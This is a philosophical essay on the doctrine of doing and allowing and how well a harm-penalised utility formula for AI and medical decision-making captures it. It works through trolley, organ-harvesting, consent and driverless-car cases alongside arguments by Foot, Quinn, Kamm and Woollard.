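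*What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, an article on a Springer Nature site, applies a causal definition of enabling to medicine. On this definition, withdrawing life support enables death, because the physician acts but the act isn't sufficient for death. Withholding treatment doesn't enable death, because it involves only omissions, and neither does medically assisted death, because the physician's act is sufficient. The medical professionals in the study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues didn't use the words they were choosing between in this way.

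### Saving 200 or losing 400

Wording can change people's judgments even when the story stays the same. Colombo reports a trolley study by Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill, in which people rated their agreement with statements about diverting the trolley. They agreed more strongly when a statement described an option as saving people than when it described the same option as killing.

The best-known experiment of this type is by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone adopts a programme against it. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group faced the same choice, but described as 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose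 the certain option, while 78% of the second group chose the gamble.

Kahneman and Tversky explained this by a change of reference point. If people start by assuming everyone will die, the 200 saved are a gain, and people avoid risks with gains. If they start by assuming everyone will live, the 400 deaths are a loss, and people take risks to avoid losses. The reference point works like the default in a harm formula. Counting each life as 1, the expected totals are as follows:

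| Default | Certain option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | Harm 0, benefit 200 | Harm 0, benefit 200 |
| Everyone lives | Harm 400, benefit 0 | Harm 400, benefit 0 |

Changing the default turns a harmless programme into one that harms 400 people. But the two options tie under either default, so even an agent who gave extra weight to harm would have no reason to switch between them. To switch, the agent must also have a different attitude to risk under each default.

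Tamara Horowitz used the experiment against the doctrine. She argued that people classify losses that depend on their conduct as harm they do, and missed gains as harm they allow. If so, the belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it would just be a by-product of how people feel about risk and loss.

Frances Kamm replied that "loss" describes how someone ends up, while "doing" and "allowing" describe how an agent brings that about. Colombo illustrates the difference with apples. I can cause you a loss by rolling your apple down a hill, or allow one by not stopping it as it rolls away. I can also keep you from a gain by diverting an apple that was rolling towards you, or by not diverting one that is rolling past. Kamm thinks that every programme in the experiment allows harm, because the disease is what kills people, and that on reflection the only correct baseline is that everyone dies.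 A causal model supports her choice of baseline. If nobody adopts a programme, 600 people die, and no available action guarantees that everyone lives, so "everyone lives" can't be the default action.

Colombo agrees with Kamm that the two distinctions are different, but thinks the wording also changes how people classify the programmes. The phrase "400 people will die" hides the role of the disease, so choosing that programme looks like a complete explanation of the deaths and therefore like doing harm. Her networks can represent this by changing the default for the 400 people from dying to living. But there is little evidence that the wording changes how people classify the programmes. Colombo notes in her thesis that Kahneman and Tversky didn't discuss doing and allowing in their paper, and the choices they recorded don't show how anyone would have classified the programmes. Horowitz's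 argument lacks the same evidence. To get it, an experimenter would have to put both wordings to people and ask whether the official who chooses the certain option kills 400 people or lets them die.

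## Whether a penalty on harm expresses the moral constraint

Suppose a modeller has found a default that sorts every case correctly, so that Ann's push counts as a harm of 1 and Ben's failure to throw the rope as 0. We would still need to know why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Richens and colleagues turn their measure of harm into a decision rule by adding an extra penalty for the harm an agent does. This makes harm harder to justify in one sense, because a harmful action then needs larger benefits to be worth choosing. But philosophers who defend the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing usually appeal to the victim's rights, and it isn't clear that a right works like an extra penalty.

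### The harm-penalised utility

Instead of maximising utility U, the agent maximises the harm-penalised utility

V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

where h is the harm compared with the default action and λ is the agent's harm aversion. If λ is 0, the agent simply maximises expected utility. We saw earlier that an action's expected utility exceeds the default's by its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Maximising the expected value of V is therefore the same as maximising

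E[b] − (1 + λ) E[h],

so the agent will do one unit of harm only for more than 1 + λ units of benefit.

Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate. Treatment 1 harms nobody, so its expected V is 0.8, while the expected V of Treatment 2 is 0.8 − 0.1λ. Treatment 1 therefore scores higher for any positive λ, which matches doctors' preference. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5, so if Treatment 2 is the only one available, an agent with λ above 3 will treat nobody.

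The designer has to choose λ. In an example about the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues try values of 10 and 100, reasoning that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. With λ at 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. They also find that a dose slightly below the usual optimum avoids 90% of the expected harm and loses only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

A penalty on harm differs from ordinary caution. Suppose Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and if it is risk-averse enough, it will shrink or cancel the investment. If the assistant penalises harm instead, it never lowers her expected return, because it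 distinguishes losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. This distinction is at least related to the one between doing and allowing.

### Killing one to save five

Richens and colleagues define V for a single person, whom they call the user. The doctrine matters most when one person's loss is another's gain, so we need a version of V for several people. The following extension of their definition is a new derivation.

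Suppose the hospital could save n patients by killing Billy for his organs. Let being alive be worth 1 and being dead 0, and let the default be to leave Billy alone. The penalty's effect depends on whether we add up people's utilities before or after computing the harm.

| | Leave Billy alone | Kill Billy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total utility | 1 | n |
| Harm, if we add up utilities first | 0 | max{0, 1 − n} = 0 |
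| Harm, if we compute it person by person | 0 | 1 |
| V, with utilities added first | 1 | n |
| V, with harm computed person by person | 1 | n − λ |

If we add up utilities before computing harm, killing Billy to save two people counts as no harm, because the total improves. λ is then multiplied by zero, so the hospital kills him however large λ is. If we compute harm person by person, Billy's death counts as a harm of 1, and the hospital kills him when n − 1 > λ, where n is the number of people saved. Protecting him from being killed to save five people therefore requires λ to be at least 4. With λ = 10 the hospital kills him to save twelve or more, and with λ = 100 it kills him to save 102 or more.

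Beckers and colleagues describe the approach of Richens and colleagues as summing individual harms, which corresponds to the better version. They propose protecting Billy differently, by adding a fixed penalty, α, whenever a policy harms some identifiable group much more than the average person. Billy alone can count as such a group. The penalty reflects the idea that singling him out is unfair, but unfairness isn't the whole objection. If the hospital chose its victim by lottery from a large city, nobody would face much more expected harm than average, so the penalty would not apply, yet the hospital would still be killing someone for his organs.

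The person-by-person penalty does agree with common judgment about a case of Frances Kamm's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must not turn it, though the choice wouldn't matter if harming people were no worse than failing to save them. Turning the trolley scores 5 − 5λ and leaving it alone scores 5, so any positive λ gives Kamm's answer.

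The penalty does less well with two more famous cases, which Voorhoeve (2009) describes in the introduction to his interview *Frances Kamm*. In one, you can save five people from a trolley by diverting it onto a side-track where it will kill one. In the other, you can save them only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would allow the first act and forbid the second. Both score 5 − λ, against 1 for doing nothing, so no value of λ permits one and forbids the other. The formula alone isn't to blame, because the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing doesn't separate the cases either, and its defenders need some further principle to do so.

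A less familiar pair of cases, each setting one life against five, creates a problem for the formula in particular. Most people would permit Foot's trolley driver to steer into one person and spare five. Jason Hanna imagines someone who has poisoned a teapot from which five people are about to drink. She can warn them in time only by driving down a narrow mountain path and over an innocent man lying unconscious on it. Hanna thinks it would be wrong for her to do this, even though otherwise she will have killed five people.

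| | Default: doing nothing from now on | Default: never having set off, or never having poisoned the tea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the five die | 1 | 1 − 5λ |
| Kill the one | 5 − λ | 5 − λ |

With λ = 10, the default of doing nothing from now on gives the right answer about the teapot, but the trolley hits the five. The trolley case comes out right under the earlier default, but then the poisoner drives over the unconscious man. The modeller could use a different default for each case, but nothing in the penalty justifies doing so. An agent that minimises the harm it does over time will do harm now if that reduces the total, and many defenders of the doctrine think this is a mistake about what a constraint is.

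### Penalties, prohibitions and thresholds

An absolute constraint removes harmful actions from consideration before the agent compares the rest. *Bounded Morality* (2026) formalises rule-based ethics this way, as a hard barrier around the admissible actions. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI, similarly holds that constraints limit what an agent may do to pursue its objective and that the agent doesn't trade them off against that objective. Under an absolute constraint, the hospital never kills Billy, whether doing so would save five people or five million.

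Few defenders of the doctrine want a constraint as strong as that. Woollard argues for a constraint that is significant but not absolute, and many people think that it can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. Suppose one may kill an innocent person only to save at least a thousand others. A penalty with λ = 998 has the same effect when the choice is between one life and many, but a threshold and a large λ have different effects in other cases.

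The penalty is weighed against the total benefit, so many small benefits can outweigh a killing just as a few large ones can. If curing a headache is worth 0.001, an agent with λ = 10 will kill one person to cure more than 11,000 headaches, and an agent with λ = 998 will do so to cure more than 999,000. Beckers and colleagues discuss Alastair Norcross's claim that most people regard one premature death as a greater harm than any number of moderate headaches. A rule that permits killing only to save lives can be consistent with this judgment, but a finite penalty can't unless the modeller also stops small benefits from adding up.

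The penalty is also the same however the other deaths would come about. An agent with λ = 10 would kill one innocent person to stop a murderer from killing twelve, just as it would to save twelve people from a disease. A threshold of a thousand lives would stop it in both cases, but only because twelve is below the threshold. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a "deontological agent". One article gives more moral weight to causing harm than to allowing it, and another forbids the agent to violate a constraint even to prevent others from committing similar or greater violations.

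Penalties handle uncertain outcomes better than an absolute ban on risking harm. Almost any medical treatment could harm the patient, so a ban would rule out nearly all of medicine, whereas a penalty only subtracts λ times the expected harm from a treatment's value. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise for AI systems, in which some constraints apply above a certain probability but remain separate from the preferences the system trades off. Its list of possible constraints includes consent and the protection of third parties.

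Absolute constraints can also leave an agent with no permissible option. *Position* treats refusing a request as the fallback, since a refusal satisfies every constraint. That works for a chatbot, but if the default is never to have set off, the trolley driver has no such option, because he kills someone whether he steers or not. The penalty still ranks killing one as better than killing five.

Over a long enough period, though, both approaches may recommend doing nothing. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing leads to paralysis, because whatever we do now may have unforeseeable effects that harm people in the distant future. Driving to the shops slightly alters the traffic, which may change who has accidents for years to come. Suppose the trip brings expected harms of K to some people and expected benefits of K to others. An absolute constraint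 on expected harm forbids the trip. Under the penalty, these effects change the trip's value by K − (1 + λ)K = −λK, a loss that can easily exceed the value of the groceries. A modeller can avoid this by counting only foreseeable harm to particular people, but then needs a reason for excluding other harm.

### Rights and having a say

Foot justifies the doctrine by distinguishing negative rights, which are rights against interference, from positive rights, which are rights to aid or support. She thinks it usually takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding goods or services from him. This fits the penalty well, since λ could measure how much more justification interference needs. But Foot mostly relies on our agreement that negative rights are stronger, which is close to the claim the doctrine's critics reject.

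Quinn, who also defends the doctrine through rights, offers a deeper argument. He asks us to imagine a morality that treats killing and letting die alike, and a person trapped on a road, blocking a rescue. Under this morality, others may crush him whenever they would gain more than he would lose. They must spare him when his loss would be greater, but only because it is greater, not because he has authority over his body. Quinn concludes that the person's body wouldn't really be his and would seem to belong to the human community. On Quinn's view, something is a person's own only if his say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others.

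Setting λ = 0 in the penalty gives the morality that Quinn rejects. Raising λ to 10 gives the trapped man considerable protection, since other people's gains must now be more than eleven times his loss. But this only counts his loss more heavily. The balance of gains and losses still determines what may happen to him, and he has no say in it.

The difference shows up when someone agrees to be harmed. Suppose that losing a kidney costs the donor 0.2 and saves a patient whose life is worth 1. Compared with leaving both alone, taking the kidney changes V by

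1 − 0.2 − 0.2λ = 0.8 − 0.2λ.

With λ = 10 the change in V is −1.2, so a surgeon who maximises V turns away a volunteer. With λ below 4 the surgeon accepts the volunteer but also takes kidneys from people who refuse. No value of λ permits taking a kidney from a volunteer but forbids taking one from someone who refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that a right against harm would give a person no special say over his body if harming him were just as wrong when he asked for it.

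Richens and colleagues could reply that U stands for the person's preferences, so a willing donor may lose nothing by giving up a kidney. This helps with donors who are glad to give, but preferring an outcome isn't the same as consenting to it. A patient may want the result of an operation and still refuse to let a particular surgeon perform it. A donor may consent reluctantly, knowing she will be worse off by her own standards. Quinn's argument is about who gets to decide, and people can decide against their own preferences.

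### Howard-Snyder's objection and Woollard's reply

Even if people need some authority over their bodies, it doesn't follow that they need the authority to forbid harm in particular. Frances Howard-Snyder points out that one could divide rights in many ways, for example into those of children and those of adults, or those concerning the upper and lower halves of the body, and give one group precedence. These divisions are arbitrary, but she thinks their rationale is no worse than Quinn's for putting negative rights first.

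The same objection applies to the mathematics of the penalty. Richens and colleagues prove that, for any positive λ and any default action, an agent maximising expected V never picks an action if another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Even with an absurd default, such as always treating patients on Tuesdays, the penalty would discourage leaving people worse off than they would be under that default. The theorem guarantees consistency once someone has decided which losses to penalise, and Howard-Snyder's objection concerns that decision.

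Woollard answers the objection by appealing to imposition, which means intruding on what properly belongs to someone else. She adapts the idea from Kamm's comparison of a driver who swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian with one who does so to save a pedestrian from some other threat. The first driver swerves to avoid imposing on the pedestrian. The second makes a sacrifice because of the pedestrian's need, and a duty to make it would impose on him.

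Woollard distinguishes *causal* from *normative* imposition. A driver who hits a pedestrian causally imposes on her, because his behaviour intrudes on what belongs to her. A rule requiring him to seriously injure himself to save her would normatively impose on him, because it would make his body available for her use. She argues that a body genuinely belongs to someone only if he has some protection against both. He therefore needs a constraint that forbids others to do him harm and a permission to allow harm to others. Together these make up the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Dividing rights by halves of the body would not protect anyone's authority over their own body in this way.

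A critic might say that Woollard still has to explain why belonging protects us more against harm that others do than against harm that they allow, since we could instead have a relation, belonging*, that protects equally against both. Woollard replies that this would give each person authority over everyone else's body. If Carl's body belonged* to him, Ben and everyone else within reach would have to use their own bodies to help Carl whenever he was in danger. Bennett would presumably ask again why that matters, since he thinks the difference between positive and negative facts has no moral weight. But I think Woollard's answer improves on Quinn's, because it explains why the line falls between doing and allowing rather than elsewhere.

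The penalty also covers only half of the doctrine, because it gives an agent that maximises V a reason not to do harm but no permission to allow it. Suppose Bob, who will die of a snake bite unless he gets to hospital, could save two strangers by giving up the trip. If we leave his own loss out of h, saving them scores 2 and going to hospital scores 1, so he must let himself die. If we include his loss as a harm he does to himself, then with λ = 10 saving them scores 2 − 10 = −8, so he must not sacrifice himself. Most people would say he may do either.

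### What a modeller could add

Some of the missing elements are easy to write down. To include consent, let cᵢ = 1 if person i agrees to what the agent does to her and 0 otherwise, and charge only for harm without consent:

V = Σ Uᵢ − λ Σ (1 − cᵢ) hᵢ.

The volunteer's donation now changes V by 0.8, while taking a kidney from someone who refuses still changes it by −1.2 if λ is 10. We can normally find out whether someone has agreed without first deciding whether the act is permissible, so this addition passes the independence test.

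| Element of the justification | In the penalty already | Possible addition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Only where it changes someone's preferences | No charge for harm to which the person agrees |
| Authority to refuse | No | A constraint that only consent or a very large benefit can lift |
| What belongs to whom | Only through the choice of default | A larger λ for a person's body than for his car |
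| Permission to allow harm | No | A limit on what the agent must give up to help others |

Belonging is harder to add. Woollard thinks that we have stronger claims over our bodies than over our other possessions, and that things that can't have belongings have no such claims. We may destroy one rare tree to save several, but we may not kill one person to save several. A modeller could set λ at 0 for trees, 2 for cars and 100 for people. The verdicts would be reasonable, but the modeller would have to choose these numbers on the grounds that people have authority over their bodies and trees have none.

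The penalty doesn't pass the explanation test by itself, even when its verdicts are right. A designer who chose λ because patients dislike side effects, or because lawsuits are expensive, could end up with the same formula and the same numbers as one who accepts Quinn's or Woollard's argument. We could make this complaint about any formula for a moral rule, though, and it would be unreasonable to reject speed limits because the number on the sign doesn't explain why speeding is dangerous. A designer who already accepts Quinn's or Woollard's argument can still use the penalty to approximate what it requires.

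### Smith and Jones in the bathroom

Using V to grade people's conduct after the event would be a mistake, as Rachels's example shows. Smith drowns his young cousin, and Jones lets his own young cousin drown. With inaction as the default and each boy's life worth 1, Smith's conduct scores −λ and Jones's scores 0. If these scores measured wickedness, Jones would be a much better man than Smith, and Rachels is surely right that he isn't.

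Quinn replies that the doctrine is about how much justification an act needs, which suggests a better reading. He thinks that blame for an unjustified act depends mainly on the agent's motive and the harm he expected. With λ = 10, Smith would need to produce more than 11 units of benefit to others to justify drowning the boy. Jones would need to produce more than 1 unit to justify leaving him to drown, which he might have done by rescuing two other children instead. But both men only wanted the boy dead and had no justification at all, so the difference in what would have justified their conduct does not affect how we should judge them.

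Others deny that the cases are equal. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if this would bring the boy back to life. Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith had no chance merely to let the boy die. He adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him instead of letting him drown. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than the other two, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. The basic harm formula doesn't support Hill's judgment, because the cousin would have died anyway, so the harm compared with inaction is 0. To count the killing as harm, the modeller must hold fixed the fact that the cousin didn't drown.

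I find Hill's judgment less certain than Rachels's, since a man who goes out of his way to kill a dying child may simply strike us as more vicious. Quinn's reply doesn't depend on whether Hill is right. It implies that the doctrine can be true even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, and that a modeller should use λ to choose between actions but not to judge character.

### Reasons that apply to machines

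A designer who wants to justify building a penalty on harm into a machine has to ask which of the philosophers' reasons for the doctrine of doing and allowing still hold when the agent isn't human. Woollard's paper on driverless cars distinguishes defences of the doctrine based on features of the victim, such as Foot's and Quinn's, from those based on features of the agent, and her own defence uses both kinds of feature.

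Woollard (2010) argues in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* that because people can't check every foreseeable consequence of what they plan to do, morality can require them to notice only the harms that stand out. Suppose a man goes for a run and knocks an unbraked vehicle over a cliff. The vehicle would fall only if he ran, so a careful person would notice the danger. If it was already rolling and he failed to stop it, it would fall whether he ran or not, and nothing about his plan would draw his attention to it. Someone who does harm as a side effect has therefore usually been careless in a way that someone who allows it has not. This argument rests on the limits of human attention, so it would be weaker for a system that could check far more consequences before acting.

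Samuel Scheffler's defence also starts from the agent. He argues that to hold ourselves to moral requirements at all, we must take special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what we merely fail to prevent. It is hard to see how this argument could give software a reason to avoid doing harm if the software doesn't regard itself as answerable for anything.

The permission to allow harm may not carry over to driverless cars either. Woollard points out that a driverless car's body doesn't seem to belong to it as ours belong to us. If an empty car could save pedestrians by wrecking itself, requiring it to do so wouldn't make any person's body available for their use. The penalty was too demanding for Bob because it gave him no permission to allow harm, but the lack of that permission might not be a defect for an empty car. But if the car has passengers, it would carry them into danger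 even though they don't have to do anything themselves, and Woollard suggests that they then need protection against being harmed in this way.

The constraint on doing harm is different, because the potential victims are still people. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. She thinks the car must stop, as a human driver would have to. If the default is that the car never set out, the penalty also favours stopping for any positive λ, since driving on scores 1 − λ and stopping scores 1. *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (Hübner and White 2018) draws on Foot's negative and positive rights to distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not, and argues that crash algorithms should use this distinction instead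 of only minimising harm.

Woollard discusses an argument by Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves that autonomous machines aren't agents, so their behaviour can be morally judged only by its results. On this view, machines would ideally maximise good outcomes without a constraint against doing harm, which means setting λ at 0. But Talbot and his colleagues don't conclude that we should build them that way, because programming a machine to kill someone seems to be much the same wrong as killing him directly.

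According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm grounds the prohibition on harm in the victim's moral status. A machine can violate that status just as a human can, so the prohibition arguably applies to both, whether or not a machine is an agent. Reasons that rest on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine if it has no subjective experience.
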